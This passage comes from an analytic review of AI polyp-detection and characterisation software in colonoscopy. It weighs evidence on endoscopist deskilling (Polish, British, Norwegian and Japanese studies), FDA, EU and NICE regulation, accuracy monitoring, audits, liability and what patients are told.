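The comparison favours the rule because it excludes doubtful polyps from one group but not the other. Endoscopists working alone could also send their doubtful polyps to the laboratory. A fairer test would let them set aside the same share, about 28%, and then compare accuracy on the rest. Any improvement could be credited to the software only if disagreement with it identified mistakes better than the endoscopists' own doubts did.

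The endoscopists had also seen the label before they gave their diagnosis, so some of them may have agreed because of it. Kempt and Nagel's rule avoids this by requiring the doctor to make a diagnosis first. An endoscopy unit could do the same by hiding the label until the endoscopist has recorded a diagnosis. Endoscopists would probably agree with the software less often, which would reduce the savings, but each agreement would be better evidence that the diagnosis is correct.

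Even as tested, the rule is better suited to discarding polyps than to leaving them in place. Among polyps on which the doctor and the software agreed, about one adenoma in 15 was misdiagnosed. Neither version of the analysis gives a negative predictive value for rectosigmoid polyps, and a clinic would need one before leaving any of them in place.

### The laboratory as referee

An endoscopist who sends polyps to the laboratory can learn from the results whether she or the software tends to be right. Few medical disagreements can be checked so easily. If the doctor in Pozzi and colleagues' example withholds blood thinners and the patient recovers, she still won't know whether the patient would have done better with them.

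The laboratory diagnosis used to check the doctor and the software is also sometimes wrong. Huang, Dimbu and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy of pathology and computer-assisted optical diagnosis of diminutive colorectal polyps*, asked three expert endoscopists to review images and videos of 487 polyps without seeing the earlier diagnoses. All three agreed with high confidence on 225. Endoscopists using software had given the same diagnosis as the experts for 91.1% of these polyps, and the laboratory had done so for 76.9%.

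This doesn't show that optical diagnosis is better than histology. The experts judged the polyps by eye, so they were likely to favour other diagnoses made by eye, and the result covers only polyps that looked clear to all three. The most persuasive cases are the 21 polyps the laboratory had reported as normal tissue. The experts identified 14 of them as adenomas, and the software-assisted diagnosis had been the same for 13 of those.

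Huang and colleagues note that pathologists often revise the original report when they re-examine specimens like these. So if the endoscopist and the software both identified an adenoma but the laboratory reports normal tissue, she should ask the pathologist to look again before she sets the date of the next colonoscopy.

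## Does using the software weaken doctors' own skill?

Using the software may weaken doctors' skill, but the studies conflict. In Poland, experienced endoscopists working without the software found fewer adenomas after it entered routine use than they had before. Studies in Britain, Norway and Japan found no clear decline. All the studies tested detection software, so they don't show whether endoscopists get worse at judging a polyp's type.

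Deskilling is the loss of unaided ability through regular use of software. It matters for trust because the usual argument for relying on imperfect software depends on a competent doctor catching its errors. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre warned that relying on doctors' oversight becomes a problem if they put less effort into their own decisions once they have AI.

A hospital could easily overlook this loss of skill. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 adenomas appear on the screen. The endoscopist would notice 75 unaided, the software marks 85, and their misses are independent, so together they find about 96. If the endoscopist alone would notice only 65, together they still find about 95. But when the software is off or broken, the endoscopist misses ten more adenomas than before. Even when the software is working, the endoscopist's lost skill leads to more misses among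 any type of growth that the software rarely marks.

### The Polish study

The evidence for deskilling comes mainly from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). Four Polish centres introduced the ENDO-AID software in late 2021 as part of a trial, and it then switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. They left out each centre's first 100 colonoscopies after the introduction, to give endoscopists time to get used to the software.

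The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their unaided adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% in 795 examinations to 22.4% in 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times the earlier odds. The rate fell at all four centres, and only four endoscopists improved. But they found about 6 advanced adenomas per 100 colonoscopies in both periods, so any additional adenomas they missed were probably mostly less dangerous ones.

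A comment published with the study, quoted by Healthcare in Europe (2025), called it the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling.

Budzyń and colleagues suggest that endoscopists who get used to the software become less motivated, focused and responsible when they work without it. They cite an eye-tracking experiment by Troya and colleagues in which endoscopists moved their eyes less while using detection software. This could matter because certain gaze patterns are associated with higher polyp detection (Sivananthan, Ahmed and colleagues, *Eye tracking technology in endoscopy*, 2022). But endoscopists who search less with the software might still search properly without it.

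If the explanation is right, "deskilling" may be a misleading name. Three months is a short time for someone with decades of experience to forget what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues similarly argue that the skills of such experienced endoscopists would hardly have changed over this period for unrelated reasons. A lapse of attention is more plausible than a loss of knowledge, and it might be easier to reverse.

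### Could something else explain the drop?

The software was one of several things that changed between the two periods the study compares. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, counting those done with the software. Endoscopists may have been more rushed in the second period, but the researchers had no data on how long withdrawing the camera took.

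The new patients may also have had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues reply that the second group included more men and more sedated patients, which should have raised the ADR, and that the drop remained after statistical adjustment. But they did not know why 37% of the patients were having a colonoscopy, so they could only partly adjust for differences between the groups. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, adds seasonal variation and longer-term trends as possible explanations. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*, cautions against concluding that AI alone caused the drop.

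The examinations with the software on give another reason to doubt the deskilling explanation. Their ADR was 25.3%, lower than the 28.4% endoscopists achieved before the software arrived. In the pooled trials, ENDO-AID multiplied ADR by about 1.26, which would have raised 28.4% to about 36%. Deskilling could explain a rate below 28.4% only if endoscopists lost more by relaxing than they gained from the software. Hurried examinations or patients with fewer adenomas would explain why ADR was low after the software arrived, whether it was on or off.

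The American results also suggest that a large net loss is unusual. The limbic's *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* describes a study of 42 veterans' health facilities that received GI Genius and 97 that did not. The odds of finding an adenoma were 22% higher once the software was available. However, the study did not measure doctors' skill without the software.

Budzyń and colleagues suggest, based on the Polish figures, that randomised trials may have exaggerated the software's benefit because endoscopists in the comparison groups had become worse at working without it. In the Polish data, the software appeared to raise ADR by 3 points compared with unaided examinations from the same months, but ADR with the software was 3 points lower than in the months before its introduction. The same problem could affect any trial in which the same endoscopists examine both groups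 of patients.

Chance may also have enlarged the drop. At the centre with the highest initial rate, ADR fell from 39.7% to 27.6%. At the other three combined, it fell from 24.7% to 20.2%, based on the published counts, and this smaller fall could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge possible regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually high result to be followed by a more ordinary one. That could explain why ADR fell furthest at the centre where it started highest, but not why it fell at all four, unless all four had unusually high rates that autumn.

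Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News that the size and consistency of the drop pointed to "a genuine change in behavior". They were more guarded in the journal's correspondence pages, where they called their work hypothesis-generating and said that trials must determine whether the effect is real.

They were replying to several letters, including one by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. Van de Sande and colleagues argue that endoscopists may be reallocating their skill, practising spotting polyps less and giving more attention to exposing the lining or deciding what to do with a growth. They consider this harmless as long as hospitals preserve the skills endoscopists need when the software fails. Another letter raised sessile serrated lesions (SSLs), which the Polish ADR did not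 count. Budzyń and his co-authors agreed that deskilling might be worse for these lesions because they take more mental effort to detect.

### Studies that took the software away again

A better test is to measure endoscopists before they use the software, while they use it, and after they stop. The British NAIAD trial does this with GI Genius in three phases of three months each. *A Nationwide study of Artificial Intelligence in Adenoma Detection* (2025) reports interim results for 34 endoscopists and 1,418 patients at the first eight of 29 hospitals.

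In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) report a Norwegian trial designed to look for learning and deskilling. They followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies and measured the share in which the endoscopist found a polyp of at least 5 mm, rather than ADR.

| Group | Before | With software | After removal |
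|---|---|---|---|
| NAIAD, all endoscopists (ADR) | 27.0% | 36.0% | 26.0% |
| NAIAD, non-experts (ADR) | 19.0% | 35.2% | 22.8% |
| NAIAD, experts (ADR) | 40.0% | 36.5% | 31.1% |
| Norway, inexperienced (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Norway, experienced (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

On average, the NAIAD endoscopists returned to their starting level, which suggests that they neither lost nor gained skill. The experts' results fell by 9 points, but there were only about 12 experts, and the differences between phases could easily be due to chance. Some regression to the mean was also likely, because experts could join the trial only if their ADR was above 40%. Even so, the interim results can't rule out a loss among experts as large as the one in Poland.

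The Norwegian results are more precise. Among experienced endoscopists, the odds of finding a polyp of at least 5 mm after the software was removed were 0.93 times the original odds, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. That interval is compatible with a true fall of about 5 percentage points, but not with one as large as the Polish estimate.

Both results could still be right, because the studies measured different things. An inattentive endoscopist would probably start by missing more of the tiny adenomas, and the Norwegian measure leaves out polyps smaller than 5 mm. The Norwegian and NAIAD endoscopists also had a continuous period without the software, during which careful habits could have returned, whereas in Poland the days without the software fell between days with it.

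After the software was removed, the seven inexperienced Norwegian endoscopists had almost the same odds of finding a polyp as at the start (1.03 times, after adjustment for differences between patients). But practice might have hidden a loss of skill, because these examinations took place about a year and a half later, on average, than those in the first phase, and the endoscopists would normally have improved in that time. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer examinations after the software was removed.

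A Japanese study resembles the Polish one more closely, because endoscopists kept working both with and without the software. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues followed endoscopists for three years at a Yokohama hospital where half of the examination rooms had the software. They analysed 4,712 colonoscopies and found no decline in those done without it. Endoscopists whose ADR had been at least 25% at the start improved in unaided examinations, while the others did not change significantly.

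The hospital had no group of endoscopists who never used the software, so the improvement might have come from ordinary practice. The patients examined with the software also differed from those examined without it. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the researchers acknowledge that endoscopists found 31 invasive cancers without the software and 16 with it, in groups of equal size, and think the most likely reason is unmeasured differences between patients. An editorial on the study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, finds the results reassuring but notes that they come from one centre, that developers of the software took part in the study, and that it did not include beginners.

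### Can the software teach?

Detection software could train endoscopists by repeatedly showing them growths they would have missed. Pedersen and colleagues expected the improvement to last after they removed the software, but it did not. In NAIAD, the non-experts' ADR was about 4 points higher after removal than at the start, a difference too small to be convincing in a group of about 22.

The most favourable evidence comes from Kraków. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared three endoscopists who trained with ENDO-AID with three who trained without it. Each had done at least 500 supervised colonoscopies. The researchers looked at the first 1,000 unaided examinations each endoscopist did after training.

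Doctors who had trained with the software had an adenoma detection rate of 35.5%, compared with 30.3% for the others. Those trained with the software also found sessile lesions in more patients (12.5% compared with 7.1%). They took about a minute longer to withdraw the camera, and Orzeszko and colleagues suggest that frequent alerts during training had taught these doctors to inspect the bowel more thoroughly. However, withdrawal times were missing for 38% of patients.

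Although this study included 6,000 patients, it compared the two kinds of training in only six trainees. Suppose endoscopists' true ADRs vary with a standard deviation of 5 points, which is modest given that Orzeszko and colleagues cite a range of 14 to 36% among trainees. Two groups of three would then differ by 5 points or more about one time in five, even if the training made no difference. The researchers also did not assign the trainees randomly. So there is only weak evidence that the software can teach.

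None of this settles when trainees should start using the software. *Embedding artificial intelligence literacy in endoscopy training* (Lei, Marlicz and colleagues, 2026) suggests that early use might encourage careful inspection but could also make trainees dependent on the software. The paper recommends teaching trainees to work with AI instead of keeping it from them.

### Protecting the skill

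In December 2025, the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy published *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy*, by Mori, Kopylov and colleagues. At least 90% of the voting experts accepted each of its six statements. Under the curriculum, endoscopists should have basic competence in ordinary endoscopy before they use AI, understand how it works, and practise with approved systems. They should also know about the biases that affect how they use its advice, and learn not to rely on AI alone. Hospitals should monitor measures such as adenoma detection rate before, during and after they introduce a system, and consider withdrawing it if performance suffers.

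These statements are expert opinion, because the panel found no prospective studies on which to grade them. It also found no study, in endoscopy or elsewhere, that tested training in how to interact with AI. Some of the panel's more specific suggestions have little support so far. For example, it recommends making the software's workings more transparent to reduce bias, but explanations have not reliably helped doctors tell good advice from bad.

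Monitoring doctors' unaided skill is sensible but needs a lot of data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in adenoma detection rate from 28% to 22%, a hospital would need roughly 800 unaided examinations from each period. With 100 from each, a more realistic number for one endoscopist, the margin of error on the change would be about 12 percentage points either way. A hospital could therefore detect a general decline but would usually miss one in a single endoscopist. It would also have to keep doing some examinations without the software for comparison.

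Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular practice with the software off, in routine work or in simulation, and separate audits of performance with and without it. No trial has tested whether such practice prevents deskilling, and the indirect evidence is mixed. Once the software was introduced, the Polish endoscopists still did nearly half of their examinations without it, yet their unaided adenoma detection rate (ADR) fell. The Yokohama endoscopists also kept working without it, but their unaided ADR did not fall. If the Polish drop was real, switching the software off on some days may not be enough to prevent deskilling.

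Other proposals are meant to keep endoscopists thinking while the software is on. Lei and colleagues suggest simulated cases in which the software and the trainee disagree. Budzyń and colleagues suggest cognitive forcing, which makes people think a case through before accepting advice, for example by requiring their own answer first. Behavioural research offers some support for cognitive forcing, but no one has shown that it preserves endoscopists' ADR. Mori, who worked on the Polish and Norwegian studies and the curriculum, told Scientific American that there is no established solution to deskilling.

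Characterisation needs its own safeguard, because endoscopists learn to recognise polyp types partly by comparing their diagnoses with laboratory reports. If they leave more polyps in place or discard more untested on the software's advice, they will receive fewer reports. A clinic could continue to remove and test a random sample of these polyps, and have endoscopists record a diagnosis before they see the software's label. Comparing these diagnoses with the laboratory results would show whether the endoscopists' own judgement was getting worse and give them a chance to correct it.

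## Who approves and monitors the software, and who is liable for its errors?

Device regulators check that the software is safe and does what its manufacturer claims, and other bodies advise hospitals on whether to use it. None of them checks how reliable a "non-adenoma" label is in a particular clinic, so hospitals have to find that out themselves. If a mistake harms a patient, the endoscopist is still the most likely to be held liable.

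### What American clearance covers

The FDA puts polyp detection software in class II, its middle risk category. Innolitics' *MAGENTIQ-COLO (ME-APDS)*, a copy of an FDA record, sets out the rules for this class. The manufacturer must test the software in clinical use and on recorded video, measure any delay or loss of quality in the picture, and show that doctors can use it correctly. The instructions must warn against over-reliance and state that the software is not for diagnosing or characterising lesions. The rules do not require evidence that fewer patients develop cancer.

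A manufacturer usually gets clearance by showing that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. The database *FDA Product Code QNP* lists 18 clearances for detection software since 2021, several of them for new versions of the same product.

American clearance can be narrower than European approval. NICE lists GI Genius, CADDIE and MAGENTIQ-COLO as products that also characterise polyps, but their recent American clearances cover only detection. The FDA has a separate class for software that reports features of a lesion "that may be used for diagnosis" without recommending treatment. Software that characterises polyps seems to belong in that class, and its manufacturer would have to apply for that use. Endoscopists therefore can't treat an American clearance for detection as evidence that the same company's software characterises polyps accurately.

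### When the software changes

Two clearances from spring 2026 show how the FDA handles updates. In the first, Magentiq Eye retrained the network in MAGENTIQ-COLO, which could change every box it draws. The company tested the new version on 252 recorded colonoscopies containing 806 polyps. The software marked 96.9% of the polyps in at least one frame and 90.9% in seven frames in a row. The company relied on the clinical trial of the original version instead of running a new one. The FDA cleared the update 29 days after receiving the application.

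In the second, Cosmo wanted GI Genius to run other programs in the background, such as reporting tools, and to exchange data with outside devices. The detection network stayed the same. Cosmo had to show the FDA that a fault in a background program could not alter the detection output, and that an outside connection could not be used to control it. The company again relied on its original clinical trial.

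Trials take years, so it is reasonable not to demand a new one for every update. But a test on recorded video can't show how endoscopists will respond to a retrained network, for example whether they will ignore it if it raises more false alarms. Magentiq Eye also compared the new version with the previous one, not with the version in the original trial. Over several updates, small differences could add up to a large one.

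The test videos also provide little evidence about some patients. Magentiq Eye knew the patient's race for only 349 of the 806 polyps, and just six of those came from African American patients. Only 35 polyps were 10 mm or larger, so the videos were a weak test of the software on the polyps that matter most.

The FDA can also approve a manufacturer's plan for future changes in advance, so that those changes don't need a new application. The FDA record for a Fujifilm detection product cleared in August 2026 shows no such plan. Manufacturers can make minor changes without asking the FDA, but they must review and document them. A hospital that has checked its software against histology should therefore ask the supplier what each update changes, and repeat the check if the supplier has retrained the network.

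### European classes and the AI Act

European law sorts medical devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, in order of increasing risk. Manufacturers can certify most class I devices themselves. From class IIa upwards, an independent organisation called a notified body has to assess the device.

NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect or characterise colorectal polyps* (2026) lists GI Genius in class IIb and six other products in class IIa. Two of the six, Discovery and ENDO-AID, were in class I in NICE's *Artificial intelligence software to help detect and characterise colorectal polyps* (2024). The change probably reflects the EU's newer device rules, which put most diagnostic software in a higher class.

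The EU's AI Act will add duties for manufacturers of high-risk systems, which include medical AI that needs a notified body's assessment. Manufacturers will have to manage the quality of their training data, keep logs, design the software so that people can oversee it, and tell users how accurate it is. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

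### Why NICE allowed detection but not characterisation

A company can sell its software once regulators approve it, but a health service still has to decide whether to pay for it. In March 2026, NICE allowed English hospitals to use six detection products for four years while the companies gather more evidence. The six are CADDIE, CAD EYE, ENDO-AID, EndoScreener, GI Genius and MAGENTIQ-COLO. NICE will check every year that the companies are collecting the evidence, and it can withdraw the guidance if they are not.

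It restricted four other detection products to research. Three had not clearly raised the adenoma detection rate (ADR), and the manufacturer of the fourth, ENDOANGEL, had supplied no cost data. It also left out CADDIE at first, until the manufacturer provided its missing cost data.

The committee accepted that the six products raise ADR. It was not convinced that they help endoscopists find more large adenomas or sessile serrated lesions (SSLs), so it could not tell whether they prevent cancer. Its clinical experts also doubted that the known link between a higher ADR and fewer cancers holds when software raises the ADR.

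This uncertainty also affected the estimates of value for money. NICE's model estimated that all nine products with cost data were worth their price, but with only about a 50% probability for each. The model also left out SSLs and some of the cost of extra follow-up colonoscopies.

Medtronic, which sells GI Genius, objected in NICE's *Draft Guidance Collated Comments* that its product deserved a full recommendation. It argued that GI Genius had more trials behind it than its competitors, and that NICE had approved AI for stroke on weaker evidence. NICE replied that more trials of ADR would not answer the main question, which is whether a higher ADR from software means fewer cancers. This seems right, because more trials would only measure ADR more precisely.

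NICE also limited detection software to research use in patients with inflammatory bowel disease or Lynch syndrome, because most trials had excluded them. The Joint Advisory Group for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy, a British professional body, wanted the two conditions treated separately because polyps in Lynch syndrome, it argued, look like those in other patients, whereas inflammation changes the appearance of both the bowel lining and the growths. This difference is a good reason to expect the software to work better in Lynch syndrome than in inflammatory bowel disease, but NICE found only two studies of patients with Lynch syndrome and kept the restriction.

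NICE restricted the use of all four products for characterisation to research, for all patients. Its reviewers found fewer studies, and many had serious weaknesses. Some tested the software without an endoscopist's judgement, which is not how English hospitals would use it, and some reported only high-confidence diagnoses. The clinical experts also objected that some products treat SSLs as insignificant. NICE wants studies to measure how accurate endoscopists are when they use the software and to test whether it can distinguish SSLs from harmless polyps.

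The committee also discussed deskilling, but reasonably decided that the existing studies could not separate it from other changes, such as a different mix of patients. But NICE's list of evidence for the companies to collect covers ADR by polyp type and size, later cancers, and changes in patients' treatment and follow-up, and leaves out how well endoscopists perform without the software. We may therefore still not know in 2030 whether the software causes deskilling.

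Four years may also be too short to show the software's effect on cancer. Hospitals could count cancers that appear soon after a colonoscopy, some of which the endoscopist will have missed. But most of any benefit from removing small adenomas would come much later.

### Similar evidence, three recommendations

Three other panels published advice on detection software in 2025, and each reached a different conclusion:

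- The American Gastroenterological Association made no recommendation for or against it, in AGA's *Use of computer-aided detection systems (CADe) in colonoscopy*.
- A panel convened by the *BMJ* advised against routine use, in *Computer aided detection and diagnosis of polyps in adult patients undergoing colonoscopy* (2025).
- The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy (ESGE) recommended it for screening and for follow-up after earlier polyps. Bretthauer, Ahmed and colleagues, in *Use of computer-assisted detection (CADe) colonoscopy in colorectal cancer screening and surveillance*, report that 13 panel members voted for this and six against.

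The *BMJ* and European panels both called their recommendations weak, meaning that the balance of benefit and harm is close or uncertain and that reasonable patients may choose differently.

The disagreement did not come from different trials. The AGA worked with the *BMJ* group on the evidence review, according to The Hospitalist, and the *BMJ* group gave its evidence tables to the European panel. The tables included a simulation of what would happen to patients in their sixties over ten years:

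| Per 10,000 patients | Without software | With software |
|---|---|---|
| Bowel cancers | 82 | 71 |
| Deaths from bowel cancer | 15 | 13 |
| Patients needing follow-up colonoscopy | 2,645 | 3,280 |

On these figures, about 58 more patients would need follow-up for each cancer prevented. But the confidence interval for cancers runs from 35 fewer to 17 more, so the software might prevent none. The simulation also assumes that the link between ADR and cancer still holds when clinicians use the software, so the estimate of 11 fewer cancers may be too optimistic.

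The *BMJ* and European panels disagreed about what patients would want. The *BMJ* panel gave more weight to the extra colonoscopies and anxiety, which are likely to affect many people, than to a small and uncertain benefit. Most of the European panel thought well-informed patients who had already agreed to a colonoscopy would want even a small chance of avoiding cancer. Neither panel had a study that asked patients about this trade-off, so both had to guess. A survey that showed patients the figures in the table could do more to settle the disagreement than another trial of ADR.

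The panels' membership may also have mattered. Three of the 21 members of the *BMJ* panel were patients and seven were specialists in research methods, while ESGE chose its panel from members with expertise in colonoscopy. But six of the ESGE voters sided with the *BMJ* view, so the evidence can support either choice.

The AGA made no recommendation for or against the software, citing very low certainty and a close balance between benefits and harms, according to Healio (2025). It also told its members that they should not feel obliged to use the software, and it expects to revise its advice as products improve. Unlike these panels, NICE could allow the software to be used on condition that the missing evidence was collected.

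### Watching for a fall in accuracy

Software can become less accurate in a clinic even if nobody changes it. The hospital may buy new endoscopes or alter the picture settings, so that polyps no longer look like those in the training images. If more patients come with positive stool tests, adenomas become more common among the clinic's small polyps. Without any visible change on the screen, the share of "harmless" labels that are correct could then fall from, for example, 95% to 84%.

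*Artificial intelligence in endoscopy* (Olabintan, Fearnley and colleagues, 2025) discusses proposals that clinicians should watch for such changes and report them, but acknowledges that this could be a burden. One endoscopist would also find it hard to detect a change. If she gets laboratory results for 20 "harmless" labels a month, she should expect one error before the change and about three after it, and the increase could easily be due to chance. A hospital that pooled 120 labels would expect 6 errors before and 19 after, which is a much clearer signal.

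Official reporting systems are unlikely to catch a mislabelled adenoma that stays in the bowel, because somebody has to notice the error before reporting it. American manufacturers have to report adverse events to the FDA, and British doctors can report faults and injuries through the Yellow Card scheme.

### Auditing polyps that no laboratory tested

If a clinic leaves or discards polyps, experts can check the diagnoses from recorded images and video. *Diagnostic performance and agreement of auditors* (Huang, Dimbu and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this works by comparing three experts' reviews of 487 diminutive polyps from Montreal with the laboratory results.

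The results depended on how the researchers combined the experts' opinions:

| | All three agree with high confidence | Two experts, with a third to settle disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Polyps the audit could judge | 229 of 487 | 487 of 487 |
| Sensitivity for adenomas | 99.4% | 88.7% |
| Specificity | 40.6% | 63.8% |

Huang and colleagues prefer the second method because it covers every polyp. The first method looks excellent at recognising adenomas, but it leaves out more than half of the polyps, including many of the doubtful ones that most need checking.

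Both methods produce many false alarms. Suppose a clinic leaves 100 polyps in place and 10 of them are adenomas, so the true negative predictive value (NPV) is 90%. At the accuracy in the table, two experts and a referee would identify about 9 of the 10 adenomas but mistake about 33 of the other 90 polyps for adenomas. The clinic would conclude its NPV was only 58% and might abandon a strategy that was working.

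The real distortion would probably be smaller. Polyps that an endoscopist has chosen to leave should look more harmless than average, so the auditors would raise fewer false alarms. Some of the apparent false alarms in Montreal may also have been real adenomas that the laboratory missed. Still, such an audit is better for comparing endoscopists, or this year with last, than for measuring how many adenomas a clinic has left behind. To measure that, the clinic would need to remove and test a sample of polyps.

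An audit can also miss the most dangerous growths. Two of the 487 polyps had severe dysplasia, and the experts missed it in both. The experts were more confident when a polyp was clearly shown, so an endoscopist's mistakes are harder to find if she records poor video.

### Who answers for a mistake?

In Britain and the United States, a patient who sues a doctor for negligence generally has to show that the doctor fell below the standard of a competent colleague and that this caused harm. Doctors who use software must still meet that standard. Olabintan and colleagues note that endoscopists remain accountable for decisions they make with AI, and manufacturers write their instructions accordingly. According to the American label for CADDIE, a detection product, as reproduced by Innolitics, the gastroenterologist is responsible for confirming whether a marked area is a polyp. The label for SKOUT,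 another detection product, has nearly the same wording, according to Innolitics.

Suppose an endoscopist follows a wrong "non-adenoma" label and leaves the polyp in place, and the patient later develops cancer. In England, she would find it hard to defend relying on the label outside a research study, because NICE has advised against that. Her defence would be stronger if she had judged the polyp harmless herself, with high confidence, and had followed ESGE's rules for leaving it. The patient would also have to show that the cancer grew from that polyp and not from another, which could be difficult after ten years.

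An endoscopist who overrules the software runs a different risk. If a cancer later appears where the software marked a lesion, a recording could show the box the endoscopist ignored. That would look bad, even though ignoring boxes is a normal part of using the software. GI Genius raised about 107 false alarms per patient in its American test, and a competent endoscopist has to dismiss nearly all of them. Ignoring a box that flickered for a quarter of a second is therefore weak evidence of carelessness. Few false alarms last several seconds, so ignoring a box that stayed on a visible growth for that long is much stronger evidence.

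An endoscopist who doesn't use detection software is probably safe from liability for now. One professional body recommends the software, another has declined to, and a panel has advised against it, so a patient would struggle to show that every competent doctor uses it.

A patient is much more likely to sue over a cancer than over a harmless polyp that was removed safely, which helps explain why so few clinics leave polyps in place or discard them untested.

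Olabintan and colleagues argue that blaming the endoscopist alone is increasingly unrealistic. A wrong label may result from unrepresentative training data, poor installation or a hospital's failure to train its staff, so developers, hospitals and regulators should share responsibility. They also warn against the "pie fallacy", the assumption that holding one party more responsible leaves less responsibility for the others. For example, a developer who failed to disclose that the software classes SSLs as "non-adenoma" and an endoscopist who ignored the obvious signs of an SSL could both be fully to blame.

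This is persuasive as ethics, but it doesn't establish how a court should divide the compensation, which is a fixed amount. Regulatory approval doesn't settle this either. In its letter clearing GI Genius, the FDA says that it does not evaluate liability warranties in contracts, so a hospital has to check what the supplier has agreed to cover.

Better records would help whoever has to decide. Olabintan and colleagues recommend audit trails that document the software's output and the points at which people made decisions. For a polyp, this could mean saving the software's label, the endoscopist's own diagnosis, the reason for any disagreement and a short video. These records could also be used in the audits described above and would protect an endoscopist who had a good reason for her decision.

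### What patients are told

Olabintan and colleagues propose that endoscopists should at least explain to patients how the software is used during the procedure, what part it plays in decisions, why they are using it, what its risks are, and how its performance may vary. They want national bodies such as the British Society of Gastroenterology to write guidance so that these explanations don't differ from doctor to doctor.

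The figures from the simulation would probably help a patient more than an account of neural networks. An endoscopist could say that the software finds more small growths, that it might prevent about one cancer for every 900 people examined, though nobody has confirmed this, and that about 6 in every 100 people would need a follow-up colonoscopy they would otherwise have avoided. The *BMJ* and European panels gave opposite advice, but both accept that patients may reasonably differ, so a patient should be able to ask for the software to be switched off.

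Patients need a fuller conversation about characterisation, because they may go home with a growth still in the bowel or never get a laboratory result. In England they should also know that the software's labels are still being researched. The endoscopist needs to discuss all this before the examination starts, because by the time she finds a polyp the patient may be sedated, and even without sedation would find it hard to weigh a small risk of cancer against a small saving.
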